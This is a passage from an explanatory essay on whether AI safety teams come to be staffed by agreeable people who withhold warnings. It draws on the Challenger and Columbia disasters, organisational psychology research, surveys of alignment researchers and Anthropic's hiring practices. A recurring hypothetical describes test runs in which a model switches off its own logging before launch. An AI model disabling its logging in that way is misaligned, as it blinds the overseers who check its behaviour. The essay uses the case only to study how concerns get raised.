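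The aviation scheme also works best when people know they have made a mistake and want to avoid a penalty, as a pilot who misreads an instruction usually does. The researcher with three odd test runs has broken no rule and needs an answer within two days, so a confidential report that someone reads next month would come too late.

### Challenger and Columbia

Reporting a problem does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. *Report to the President* (1986), by the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, describes how engineers had tried to stop the launch the night before.

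The engineers worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of each booster, and the engineers feared that the rings would seal too slowly in the cold. In a conference call with NASA, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the O-ring temperature on the coldest previous launch. NASA managers objected strongly, and Thiokol asked for a break to discuss the recommendation privately.

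During the break, two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint again and Boisjoly showed photographs of earlier damage. Both stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading anyone. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund had opposed the launch earlier that evening, but he now joined the other managers in approving it. Since his personality can't have changed in half an hour, the difference was the role his boss asked him to play.

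The reporting probability that night was 100% by the definition used here, because the engineers had warned people who could have stopped the launch. More outspoken engineers might not have made a difference. Boisjoly told the commission that he and his colleagues had to prove the launch unsafe, when they would normally have had to prove it safe. The officials who made the final decision also did not know about Thiokol's original recommendation or that its engineers still disagreed.

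Better evidence might have helped more than greater courage. In the discussion, people compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged O-rings, and they saw no clear pattern because damage had occurred in both warm and cold weather. The commission added the flights without damage and found that O-rings had suffered heat damage on 3 of 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above, and on all 4 flights at 63°F (17°C) or below.

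The loss of Columbia in 2003 also involved some silence. Foam struck the left wing during launch, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on re-entry, killing another seven people. According to the *Report* of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), engineers made three requests for images of the wing during the flight, and managers did not pursue them. One of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, then wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". But the refusal had helped to keep him quiet. He showed the email to a colleague but never sent it, and later explained that he had not wanted to go over his superiors' heads.

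### Is personality irrelevant, then?

Even if the workplace matters this much, the figures above don't support ignoring personality in hiring and relying on training managers to listen. Extraversion predicts voice nearly as well as psychological safety does on the lower estimate, and proactive people do somewhat more voluntary helpful work even after allowing for how safe they feel. Psychological safety has also proved difficult to raise, and the best field trial raised it by about 2%.

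Personality probably matters most when the workplace doesn't make clear how people should act. Psychologists call a situation strong if nearly everyone understands what they should do and what will happen if they don't, and weak if people have to work it out for themselves. In a meta-analysis, Meyer, Dalal and Bonaccio (2009) found that conscientiousness predicted job performance better in occupations that left people more freedom. Their results support the principle, but they concern performance in general, so they don't show that it holds for warnings.

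A company could make the researcher's situation strong by requiring that any test run in which a model switches off its logging go to the release committee. Shy and bold researchers would then probably report the three runs at similar rates. Without the rule, she has to decide whether 3 runs out of 200 matter, whether someone else has checked them, and whether her manager would want to know two days before a launch. A trusting person may assume a colleague has dealt with the runs, while an anxious one may check again.

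A strong situation can also push everyone towards silence. When the host of the French game show was on stage, most participants obeyed, including most of the less agreeable ones. A manager who makes it clear that the launch will happen regardless could silence nearly everyone, including people who readily speak up elsewhere.

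## Do hiring, promotion and departures favour agreeable people?

Managers affect how many warnings they hear through whom they hire and promote and how they treat people who object. If agreeable people get through each stage a little more easily, an organisation could fill up with them without anyone intending it. A well-known theory in psychology predicts that staff become more alike, which need not mean more agreeable.

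### The attraction-selection-attrition model

The American psychologist Benjamin Schneider set out the theory in a presidential address published in 1987, which Jackson and Chung describe in *The People Make the Place Complicated*. According to Jackson, Brett and colleagues, most researchers in Schneider's field explained behaviour at work by an organisation's structure, technology or environment. Schneider thought that people mattered more, and that organisations gather similar people in a repeating cycle.

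The cycle starts with a founder who has certain goals. People apply if they expect to fit in (attraction, in Schneider's terms). Managers choose applicants with the qualities they want, often qualities their existing staff have (selection). Some new employees don't fit and leave (attrition). Those who remain attract and choose the next group, and none of this requires anyone's personality to change.

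Small preferences can add up. Suppose half of the people qualified for a job are agreeable, and that they are 1.2 times as likely as the others to apply, 1.2 times as likely to be hired if they apply, and 1.2 times as likely to still be there five years later. Among those who remain, there would be 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73 agreeable people for every less agreeable one, so the agreeable share would have risen from 50% to 63%.

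The same cycle could just as easily reduce the share of agreeable people. In a company with a blunt, argumentative founder, people who hate arguing wouldn't fit in. *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality* (2021) describes a study by Giberson, Resick and Dickson that found employees' personalities tended to match their chief executive's.

### Do colleagues really have similar personalities?

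In *Personality and organizations* (1998), Schneider, Smith and colleagues tested the theory on about 13,000 managers at 142 American organisations. They used the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire with four scales. The one closest to Big Five agreeableness measures whether people decide by logic or by personal and social values. The organisation a manager worked for accounted for 24% of the variation in scores, or 16% after allowing for differences between industries.

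*Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality* repeated the test on 2,745 managers at 165 organisations in 30 European countries, with much weaker results. The organisation accounted for 0.3% to 4.1% of the variation, depending on the scale. On the scale closest to agreeableness, it accounted for 3.1%. Differences between individuals accounted for more than 92% on every scale.

The American and European results may be closer than they look. If the American figure covers all four scales jointly, as such figures often do, it would correspond to only about 7% on each, since 1 − 0.93⁴ is roughly 0.25. The European analysis also better accounted for chance differences between small groups of managers.

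A figure of 3% implies only modest differences between employers. At an employer one standard deviation above average on such a trait, about 57 of every 100 managers would score above the general median. At an employer two standard deviations above average, which would be rare, about 64 would. An employer whose staff were unusually agreeable on average would still have many less agreeable people.

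People's occupation may shape this mix more than their employer does. Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues studied 6,582 people in eight organisations and eight occupations in *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level*. They found that people in the same organisation or the same occupation had relatively similar personalities. In two other studies that the European paper reviews, the occupation or job had a larger effect than the organisation. If the members of a safety team are alike, it may be mostly because of who chose that kind of work.

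These results all describe a single point in time, but Schneider's theory is about change over time. *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality* (Denton, 1999) compared employees with different lengths of service at an organisation. Personalities varied less among longer-serving employees, as Schneider would expect. But when Denton compared whole groups, those with longer average service varied more in extraversion.

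In-Sue Oh and colleagues followed several samples over time in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* (2018). They found that staff became more alike, to varying degrees, and that selection contributed more to this than attraction or attrition. The effect was stronger for extraversion than for the other traits. Extraversion also has the clearest link to speaking up of any Big Five trait, so a company that keeps hiring reserved people may lose more warnings than one that keeps hiring agreeable people.

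### Hiring for fit

Rivera (2012), in *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, interviewed 120 people involved in hiring at elite American law firms, investment banks and consultancies. They wanted competent candidates who also resembled them in leisure pursuits, experiences and self-presentation, and they often gave this similarity more weight than concerns about productivity. At the law firms, more than 70% of evaluators named fit as the top criterion in a job interview, according to Chief Learning Officer's *Playmates vs. Professionals*.

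Fitting in is different from being agreeable. An interviewer who rows and enjoys arguing might prefer another argumentative rower to a gentle chess player. But Rivera's interviewers also wanted colleagues they would enjoy being around, which probably helps candidates who are pleasant to talk to. She studied shared culture rather than personality traits, so we can't tell from her results whether the preference for similar candidates or for pleasant ones is stronger.

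Whether an interview favours agreeable people seems to depend on its form. *Comprehensive meta-analysis of the construct validity of the employment interview* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2002) compared conventional interviews with structured ones about candidates' past behaviour. Ratings in conventional interviews partly reflected all of the Big Five traits, including agreeableness, while ratings in the structured interviews mainly reflected job knowledge, experience, judgement and social skills. So an employer who relies on informal interviews probably favours agreeable candidates somewhat. But such an employer also favours extraverted candidates, who tend to speak up more, and the two preferences could have opposite effects on how many concerns get raised.

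Managers may also hire agreeable people for the sound reason that they want a team that works well together. The European paper summarises a study by Halfhill and colleagues of 47 military teams, in which teams with higher average agreeableness and conscientiousness received better performance ratings.

### Pay and power

Once people have a job, agreeable people seem to earn a little less. Judge, Livingston and Hurst (2012), in *Do Nice Guys-and Gals-Really Finish Last?*, found this gap in several samples, and it was larger among men. Metro's *Study*, a newspaper report on the research, puts the pay advantage of less agreeable men at 18%. Judge and colleagues also found experimental evidence of a backlash against agreeable men, perhaps because they don't behave as people expect men to.

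The average across many studies is far smaller. *The Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Traits and Earnings* (Vella, 2023) pooled 52 studies and found that a person one standard deviation higher in agreeableness earned about 1.7% less. The effects of personality shrank considerably when Vella allowed for publication bias. *The Big Five Personality Traits and Earnings* (Alderotti, Rapallini and Traverso, 2022) pooled 63 articles and found a correlation of −0.035 between agreeableness and earnings after the original researchers' adjustments, which corresponds to about 0.1% of the variation in earnings. Of the 86 estimates compared, 42% were significantly negative, 5% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significant.

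Lower pay doesn't necessarily mean that employers value agreeable people less. Alderotti and colleagues suggest that agreeable people may choose caring jobs, which tend to pay less. They may also bargain less hard for a salary, which would give employers a financial reason to hire more of them.

Power is more relevant to safety than pay, since the people at the top decide whether to act on a warning. In *People with disagreeable personalities*, Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) measured the Big Five traits of American students in two studies, of 457 and 214 people, and contacted them again about 14 years later. The more disagreeable students had no more power at work than the more agreeable ones. The standardised coefficients were 0.05 and 0.02, neither of them significant, compared with 0.25 and 0.24 for extraversion.

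The second study helps explain this. The participants and 540 of their co-workers rated the participants' behaviour at work. The table shows how four kinds of behaviour correlated with the traits measured 14 years earlier and with current power.

| Behaviour at work | Example | Disagreeableness | Extraversion | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant and aggressive | Intimidating others | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
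| Political | Building alliances with influential people | −0.09 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Communal | Caring about others' well-being | −0.23 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Competent | Being highly effective at the job | −0.11 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was linked to having more power, but they were also less generous and caring, which was linked to having less. The two effects cancelled out. Extraverted people showed more of every behaviour that was linked to having power.

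Anderson and colleagues also found that disagreeable people did not do better in combative organisations. However, all the participants had attended universities in the United States, and the results might differ elsewhere. By contrast, *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy, 2025) cites earlier research in which people who were extraverted but not very agreeable tended to enter leadership positions. Anderson and colleagues measured personality before people started their careers, so their results are better evidence about promotion. They suggest that promotion favours extraverts and makes little difference to how agreeable an organisation's leaders are.

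The disagreeable people in this research were quarrelsome, cold and selfish. Not everyone who objects to a decision is like that, so even a clear result on disagreeable people would not show what happens to people who object.

### How managers treat people who object

In *The risks and rewards of speaking up* (2012), Burris compared challenging voice, which tries to change accepted policies or practices, with supportive voice, which defends them. The research included two experiments and a field study at 281 restaurants. The field data came from store managers and their supervisors, according to the Institute for Public Relations. People who used more challenging voice got worse performance ratings and less support for their ideas.

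Chamberlin and colleagues found that employees who give more warnings tend to get lower ratings, but that correlation alone can't show why. Burris found the same pattern in an experiment that varied how someone spoke up and kept the rest of the situation the same, so at least part of the penalty seems to come from the challenge itself. Managers' impressions of the speaker as disloyal or threatening helped explain the penalty.

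A good relationship with the manager may not protect people from this. University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows* reports on research into prohibitive voice. The researchers expected employees who were close to their managers to give more warnings, and the managers to be more receptive. Charlice Hurst, one of the researchers, said that "neither was true". A friendly researcher who gets on well with her boss may therefore be no more likely to mention the three odd test runs, and her boss may be no more willing to listen.

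Such a penalty could keep objectors out of senior positions even if promotion is not biased for or against disagreeable people. Suppose one of two equally agreeable researchers challenges a launch and then gets a lower performance rating. She becomes less likely to run the team, and whoever does run it has less experience of objecting. Burris measured ratings rather than careers, so how often this happens is unclear.

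### Who leaves, and who suffers for reporting

Schneider expected people to leave an employer if they didn't fit in. Rossetti and colleagues tested this idea for occupations rather than employers, using a German survey that followed workers from 2005 to 2017. They compared each person's Big Five traits with those of others in the same occupation. Agreeableness was the only trait on which leavers consistently differed more from stayers than stayers differed from one another. This gap was statistically significant in all four periods they examined.

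But the average difference in agreeableness between a leaver and a stayer was only 1% to 2% larger than the average difference between two stayers. This gap was statistically significant because the researchers compared hundreds of thousands of pairs. The comparison also doesn't show whether leavers were more or less agreeable than stayers. Leavers may be more abrasive than their colleagues in a friendly occupation and gentler in a harsh one.

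Some employees leave because of what they reported. Al-Thani and Wright (2026) reviewed research on the financial sector in *Whistleblowing in financial practice*. They describe reprisals as common, with whistleblowers losing their jobs and reputations. In one theory they describe, a report is an attempt to influence the organisation, and the people in charge may retaliate to keep control.

Surveys of whole workforces suggest that most people who report wrongdoing escape serious mistreatment. In the Australian public-sector survey described earlier, about 22% of public-interest whistleblowers said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly for reporting. In the 2010 survey of US federal employees, about a third of those who believed others had identified them as the source of a report said they had experienced threats or reprisals. That figure excludes people who remained anonymous.

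Because both surveys covered only current staff, the true rates of retaliation are probably higher, especially for the worst kinds. The figures also don't show how many people left because they had reported something. To find out, researchers would have to follow people who report problems and compare them with colleagues who saw the same problem and said nothing, since some of those colleagues would leave too.

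Retaliation probably silences more people by frightening them than by removing them. If 100 Australian public employees observed wrongdoing, about 17 would make a public-interest report, and about four of those would say they had been worse off for it. Even if all four left, the makeup of the staff would hardly change, but the other 96 could hear what had happened to them. Al-Thani and Wright cite evidence that people report less when they expect retaliation to harm them more. The federal survey is a reason for caution, though, because it showed no clear link between employees' fear of reprisal and whether they had reported wrongdoing.

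### When colleagues resent the objector

Colleagues can make an objector's life difficult even if managers don't. In *The rejection of moral rebels*, Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008) asked some participants to do a racist task and then judge someone who had refused to do it. People who had only observed did not dislike the refuser, but participants who had gone along with the task did. They expected the refuser to look down on them, which helped to explain the dislike. Participants who had first described a trait or value that was important to them did not dislike the refuser.

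Observers' opinions also depend on why they think someone spoke up. In an online experiment, 742 people imagined working at a hospital where one doctor had billed an insurer for more services than the patients received, and another doctor found out. They rated the second doctor's moral character from 1 to 6, and the average rating depended on what he did next.

| What the doctor did | Average rating of his character |
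|---|---|
| Told the hospital's compliance department | 4.07 |
| Told the authorities | 3.87 |
| Told a national newspaper | 2.83 |
| Told nobody | 2.64 |

Participants rated him higher if they thought he wanted to help others or do the right thing, and lower if they thought he wanted to harm someone or benefit himself. Going to a newspaper made him look only slightly better than saying nothing, perhaps because people saw it as an attempt to damage the hospital.

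These participants had not taken part in the fraud, so they were more like the observers in the racist task than the people who went along with it. A real objector often has to face colleagues who went along. If the researcher raises the three test runs at the release meeting, some people there may have seen the same runs and decided to ignore them. They could easily hear her question as an accusation, even if she never mentions them, and an apologetic tone may not prevent that.

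### Agreeable people and people who agree

There is much stronger evidence that organisations penalise people for objecting than that they select for agreeableness itself. Burris found that managers rate challengers lower, both in workplaces and in experiments. Informal interviews may slightly favour agreeable people, but agreeable people earn slightly less, and agreeableness seems to be unrelated to power. Comparing the careers of people who did and didn't object would probably reveal more about whether a company filters out objectors than giving its staff a personality test.

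Employers can also select for agreement with their mission, which is easy to confuse with agreeableness. Such a test would admit a quarrelsome applicant who believes strongly in the company's goals and might reject a kind, patient one who doubts them. *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality* treats values and personality separately for a similar reason. Employees are more likely to stay if their values match the organisation's, and staff tend to become more alike in values and interests as an organisation matures. Values also change more easily than personality, so people may come to share the mission after they join.

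Agreement with the mission could make warnings either more or less likely. If the researcher joined because she wanted to prevent harm from AI, she may feel she has to object when a launch looks unsafe. If she joined because she believes the world will be safer if her company stays ahead of its competitors, she may decide that a week's delay would do more harm than three odd test runs. She could reach that conclusion without being afraid of her manager or reluctant to upset her colleagues.

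In that case, she would no longer have a concern to withhold. If everyone on the team had joined for the same reason, the others might not have one either. Surveys of silence would miss this because they ask about concerns people chose not to raise. A company could hire outspoken people, treat them well when they object, and still hear nothing about a problem that everyone had dismissed because of their shared beliefs.

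## What are AI safety researchers like, and whom do employers choose?

If employers picked agreeable people for AI safety work, the people doing it should score high on agreeableness. The best available data are on alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. They seem to be about as agreeable as other people.

### How agreeable are alignment researchers?

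In 2024, the software company AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers about their personalities, moral values and opinions of the field. It found nearly all of its roughly 125 respondents by posting on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that respondents scored significantly higher than the general population on four of the Big Five traits. The gap was largest for neuroticism, followed by openness, conscientiousness and extraversion. Respondents scored slightly lower on agreeableness, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

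The survey's sample of 125 people is large enough to rule out strong selection for agreeableness. If the field took only people from the more agreeable half of the population, their average agreeableness would be about 0.8 standard deviations above the population's. The survey's average is uncertain by a little under 0.2 standard deviations either way, so a gap of 0.8 would have been obvious. Weaker selection could have gone unnoticed. The three small preferences in the previous section's example raised the share of agreeable people from 50% to 63%, which would raise the average by only about 0.2 standard deviations.

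The comparison also has two flaws. The general-population figures came from the paper that validated the questionnaire, whose sample appears to consist only of Brazilians. Also, 84% of the alignment researchers were men. Women score higher on agreeableness on average, so a mostly male group should score below a mixed population even if nobody selected for anything. Compared with other men, alignment researchers might be slightly more agreeable than average.

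It is also unclear how well the respondents represent the field. Most were under 30, though 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. They worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and many smaller groups, but nobody named Google DeepMind as an employer. AE Studio gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent, and respondents directed 40% of this money to AI Safety Camp, a training programme. This could mean many of them were newcomers, but the camp had said publicly that it was short of funds, so experienced researchers had a reason to choose it too.

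AE Studio has published the anonymised answers in a repository called *alignment survey dashboard*, so anyone could compare these researchers with people of the same age, sex and country. That would be a much better test than the published comparison.

### Why another survey found less agreeableness

How agreeable a group looks depends on which statements its members rate. In 2018, the research organisation Rethink Priorities included a short personality test in its survey of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of helping others and include many people in AI safety. In 2024, AE Studio surveyed about 250 effective altruists alongside its survey of alignment researchers, and got rather different results from the 2018 survey.

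| | Alignment researchers (AE Studio) | Effective altruists (AE Studio) | Effective altruists (Rethink Priorities) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2024 | 2018 |
| Respondents | about 125 | about 250 | about 1,500 |
| Agreeableness, compared with the general population | slightly lower, not significant | higher | no clear difference |
| Extraversion | higher | higher | no clear difference |
| Neuroticism | higher | higher | lower among men |

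The most likely reason for the difference in agreeableness is that the 2018 test measured quarrelsomeness and AE Studio's did not. For the 2018 test, Rethink Priorities had people rate themselves from 1 to 7 on two pairs of adjectives, "sympathetic, warm" and "critical, quarrelsome", and reversed the second score before averaging the two. Someone who rated herself 6 for warmth and 5 for quarrelsomeness would score (6 + 3) / 2 = 4.5, almost exactly the survey average. She would score 6 on a test with only warm adjectives.

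Many effective altruists described themselves as both warm and quarrelsome. A member of the AE Studio team suggested that people in such an intellectual community might read "critical" as "good at critical thinking", which has more to do with openness. Rethink Priorities checked and found no correlation between the item containing "critical" and either of its two openness items.

The samples differed too. AE Studio included only people who spent at least five hours a week on a cause, while the 2018 survey was open to anyone in the movement. But when Rethink Priorities looked only at people who volunteered for more than five hours a week, their average agreeableness was still closer to the average for its full sample than to AE Studio's average.

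Warm but quarrelsome people are probably high in compassion and low in politeness. If politeness makes people obey and compassion makes them care about victims, this is a promising combination for someone who evaluates AI systems. Alignment researchers may well have it, but AE Studio's questionnaire can't show whether they do.

Within AE Studio's data, effective altruists were more agreeable than alignment researchers by about a third of a standard deviation, so roughly 63 of every 100 effective altruists would score above the average alignment researcher. Part of this gap may again reflect sex, since men outnumbered women two to one among the effective altruists and nine to one among the alignment researchers. The pooled correlation between agreeableness and challenging how things are done is near zero, so a gap this size should make almost no difference to how often people speak up.

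Extraversion and neuroticism could matter more, because extraverted people speak up more and neurotic people seem to give fewer warnings. Alignment researchers scored high on both, so the two effects may partly cancel out. But these scores may also depend on the comparison group, since results for both traits differed between the two surveys of effective altruists.

AE Studio also found that alignment researchers scored low on traditionalism, which covers respect for authority, loyalty and social norms. That should make it easier for them to refuse an order or go against their group. But fewer than 15% scored 4 or more on a five-point scale of willingness to take risks, and objecting to a launch is a risk to one's career.

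### Wrong guesses about colleagues

Even someone who doesn't mind conflict may say nothing if she thinks everyone else disagrees with her. Berg and colleagues asked alignment researchers what they believed and what they thought the community believed. Respondents predicted very accurately which research directions their colleagues found promising, but they misjudged their colleagues' views on several more basic questions.

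Most of the researchers did not expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) within five years, but they thought most of their colleagues did. They also thought their colleagues saw safety research as incompatible with making AI more capable, when most did not. They overestimated by about 2.5 times how much the community valued high intelligence above other qualities, and underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making progress before such an AI arrived.

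Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately hold one view but believe that most of the others hold another. Suppose that six of the ten people at the release meeting think the three odd test runs justify a delay, but each of them guesses that only one other person agrees. If each is willing to object only with at least three allies, none of them will. All six will then leave the meeting more certain that they are in the minority, because they will assume that a majority for delay would have spoken up.

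Respondents to AE Studio's survey thought their colleagues were more alarmed than they were. This mistake gave the less worried respondents the most reason to keep quiet, and would not necessarily silence people who want to give a warning. Inside a company that is about to release a model, people might make the opposite mistake and assume that everyone else is happy to go ahead. Nobody has published a survey of such a team, and AE Studio did not ask whether respondents kept their opinions to themselves.

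People may guess wrong partly because so much of the discussion is informal. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with 17 experts on AI safety, notes that many of the field's opinions exist only "in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations". Someone who works remotely, or talks mostly with unrepresentative colleagues, could easily get the wrong impression.

Funding may also mislead people about what their community believes. When AE Studio asked effective altruists to rate how promising work on AI risk was, they gave it 3.84 out of 5 on average, but predicted that the community would give it 4.43. These predictions matched the most heavily funded causes better than people's own views did. AE Studio suggested that people were mistaking the views of the main funders, such as Open Philanthropy, for those of the whole community.

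These surveys are old for such a fast-growing field, and nobody seems to have repeated the personality questions. A February 2026 survey of leaders and prominent thinkers at a summit on existential risk covered the dangers of AI, how soon to expect advanced systems and where resources should go, but not personality. The 59 who agreed to have their answers published gave a median probability of 25% that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. The mean was 34%, so some must have given much higher figures.

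The largest employers have changed since AE Studio's survey. Gazete Oksijen's *Anthropic CEO'su işe almayacağı 4 insan tipini sıraladı* (2026), a Turkish news report, says that the AI company Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. Even if nobody left, at least 82% of its staff joined after the survey. The best available evidence of what these people are like is what the company looked for when it hired them.

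### What employers ask for

The most detailed public accounts of how an AI company chooses its staff are about Anthropic. Anthropic applies most of the criteria they describe to all applicants, not only safety researchers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the field's non-profit groups may choose differently.

Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, describes the company as "high-trust, low-ego". The company wants people to communicate "kindly and directly", assume good intentions when they disagree, and put the mission first. Its president, Daniela Amodei, told ABC News that it looks for candidates with excellent people skills "who are kind and compassionate and curious" (Fortune, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that he turns down technically brilliant candidates who would not fit into a team, according to Gazete Oksijen.

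Every candidate also has to pass a culture interview. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, describes some of the questions. Interviewers ask candidates about a moral dilemma they have faced and how they handled it. Interviewers also asked one applicant how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Other applicants remember a more general question about sacrificing revenue for safety, perhaps because interviewers work from suggested questions instead of a fixed script.

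*Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, adds that the interviewer can come from any department and can veto a candidate who has passed every technical test. The interviewer keeps asking why the candidate made a particular choice, and rewards people who admit that they found it difficult. Candidates who care only about superficial product risks, rather than the larger dangers of AI, are unlikely to pass. Candidates gain a lot of credit for well-reasoned criticism of Anthropic.

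If this account is right, the interview selects for one kind of disagreement. Candidates who agree with everything would probably do badly, and so would those who think the dangers of advanced AI are exaggerated, however politely they say so.

The interview may still give agreeable candidates a small advantage, as loosely structured interviews generally seem to. An anonymous applicant wrote on Blind, a site where employees discuss their workplaces, that they had admitted they wouldn't be happy if the shares became worthless, and that the interviewer seemed to dislike the answer. Safety teams need people who are honest about awkward subjects, as this applicant was, but one person's guess about why an interview went badly is weak evidence.

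The question about worthless shares probably can't identify people who would really object even if they suffered for it, since people predict their own courage as badly as the Amsterdam students did. Candidates also know roughly what to expect, and some spend thousands of dollars on coaching. The question about a past dilemma is more promising because it is about something the candidate did, but candidates can choose a flattering example.

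Anthropic also does not negotiate pay, according to Mills, so it can't save money by hiring agreeable people who bargain less hard.

### Low ego, kindness and commitment to the mission

These criteria sound alike, but they would not all favour the same people. *The architect behind Claude Code reveals the three things Anthropic looks for* (Burleigh, 2026) describes an interview with Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. By "low ego", Cherny means that he wants people who are comfortable proposing an idea that turns out to be bad, and who drop it when the data or a customer shows they were wrong.

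That is closer to modesty, which HEXACO counts as part of Honesty-Humility, than to agreeableness. A modest researcher can be stubborn about her evidence. If the three odd test runs came from her own evaluation, she should find it easier to admit that the evaluation had missed something. She might also give up too soon if a more senior colleague dismissed the runs as a quirk. Cherny's emphasis on data helps here, but three runs out of 200 give her little data to appeal to.

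Daniela Amodei's "kind and compassionate" is the closest of these criteria to Big Five agreeableness. It describes the compassion part of agreeableness more than the politeness part, and Anthropic asks its staff to be direct as well as kind. Many companies say they want kind people, and nobody has published personality scores for those whom Anthropic accepts and rejects, so its stated preference can't show that its staff are unusually agreeable.

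"Collaborative" is vaguer. It could describe someone who shares code, gives colleagues credit and tells them when they are about to make a mistake, or someone who is easy to work with because she never causes delays. Dario Amodei's rejection of people who don't fit into a team could remove arrogant candidates who would ignore other people's warnings, or difficult ones who would have given warnings themselves. The result depends on how interviewers recognise a bad fit, and they may not be able to tell arrogance from independence in an hour.

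People with any personality can be committed to the mission. Anthropic calls its mission the "final arbiter" in its decisions and tells employees that none of them are bystanders. An employee could take this as permission to stop a launch, or as a reason to trust the people who approved it, since they want the same thing. In another Fortune article, Dario Amodei says he is proud that everyone at the company has faith that everyone else "is working for the right reason". This trust makes it easier to raise a concern without seeming hostile, but also to assume that someone has already dealt with it.

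The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic's culture, and Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes its article at length. The article describes beliefs that people inside the company treat as obvious, including that AI more capable than humans is inevitable and that the United States must limit China's AI development. An Anthropic hiring manager told an unsuccessful candidate that the culture interview was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". That was probably a joke, but it suggests that at least one person involved in hiring thought the interview tested belief as well as character.

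The company may find this kind of selection harder to maintain as it grows. Mills reports that Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Two former employees said the question about the share price was not always part of the interview, but posts on Blind suggest that candidates were getting it in 2025. The company may have added it because more applicants were coming for the money.

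### Money, funders and references

Anthropic went public in November 2026. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned* (Fore, 2026) reports that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the initial price of $83 a share. If a delayed launch lowered the share price by 1%, that employee would lose about $400,000 on paper. Most employees probably own less than the average, because an estimated 598 of them, not counting the founders, have more than $100 million each. Even a tenth of the average stake would be a lot of money to most people.

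This can affect the researcher even if she isn't greedy. Anthropic matches employees' donations of shares, up to a quarter of what it grants them. If she has promised shares to a charity that prevents malaria, a fall in the share price would mean fewer children protected. Her colleagues' savings also depend on the price, so asking for a delay could feel like asking them to lose money because of her doubts. A kind person might find that harder than losing her own money.

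Wealth could also make people bolder. Someone rich enough never to work again has less to fear from being fired, at least once she can sell her shares. Employees who still hold shares also have a financial reason to raise concerns, because a serious accident with a released model would probably lower the share price far more than a week's delay would. Nobody has compared how often employees with large and small stakes raise concerns, so it is unclear which effect is stronger.

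Few people seem to leave Anthropic. Huxiu reports that 80% of its employees stay for at least two years, the highest share among comparable AI companies, and that engineers are eight times as likely to move there from OpenAI as to go the other way. Employees may stay because they like the work and feel able to disagree. They may also be waiting for their shares, or the interview may have kept out most of the people who would have left.

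Outside the large companies, researchers often depend on grants. About 80% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey were receiving some kind of funding for their work. When a few organisations provide most of the money, a researcher who publicly criticises one of them, or a project it supports, may worry about her next application even if the funder doesn't punish critics.

Personal references could have a similar effect. In a small field, the manager who hears a complaint may later give a reference to another employer. The applicant who described the question about worthless shares to Mills asked for anonymity for fear of losing future job opportunities. Former Anthropic employees who spoke to the Washington Post also wanted to remain anonymous, to avoid retaliation from the company. People who are this careful after an interview or a resignation may be even more careful while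 they have a job to lose. However, reporters speak mainly to people whose employers might not like what they have to say, so these cases don't show how common the fear is.

### A field of nonconformists?

Many people in AI safety would find it strange to be called too compliant. They chose to work on a danger that most people used to dismiss as science fiction, and they openly criticise their own field. In 2024, most alignment researchers told AE Studio that current research was not on track to solve the problem in time. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, although many of them worked for or alongside AI developers.

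Their attitudes to tradition and authority fit this picture, as does the quarrelsomeness many effective altruists reported. Most of Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to build a company more focused on safety. If organisations come to resemble their founders, as Schneider's theory predicts, founders who left over principles should attract people who would do the same.

But people can reject what society believes and still defer to their own group. When AE Studio asked for comments, respondents described a small, insular community in which a few thought leaders have too much influence, and worried that it had no good way of correcting its mistakes. This is a surprising criticism of a group of supposedly independent thinkers, but AE Studio used a language model to summarise the comments, so it is hard to say how many people made each complaint.

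Nonconformists also choose where to apply. Dario Amodei considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he has promised to take as long as necessary to make sure Anthropic's systems are safe. Researchers who think nobody should be building such systems are less likely to apply to Anthropic, and probably less likely to pass its culture interview if they do. Those who join may be just as argumentative. They may tell the researcher bluntly that three runs out of 200 prove nothing, or that her test was badly designed, while sharing her manager's view that the launch is worth the risk.

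## Who has spoken up at AI companies, and how?

Dozens of current and former employees have publicly warned that AI companies are not careful enough. Some argued with their managers, while others resigned, signed open letters, talked to journalists anonymously or complained to a regulator. Most of the known cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### OpenAI in 2024

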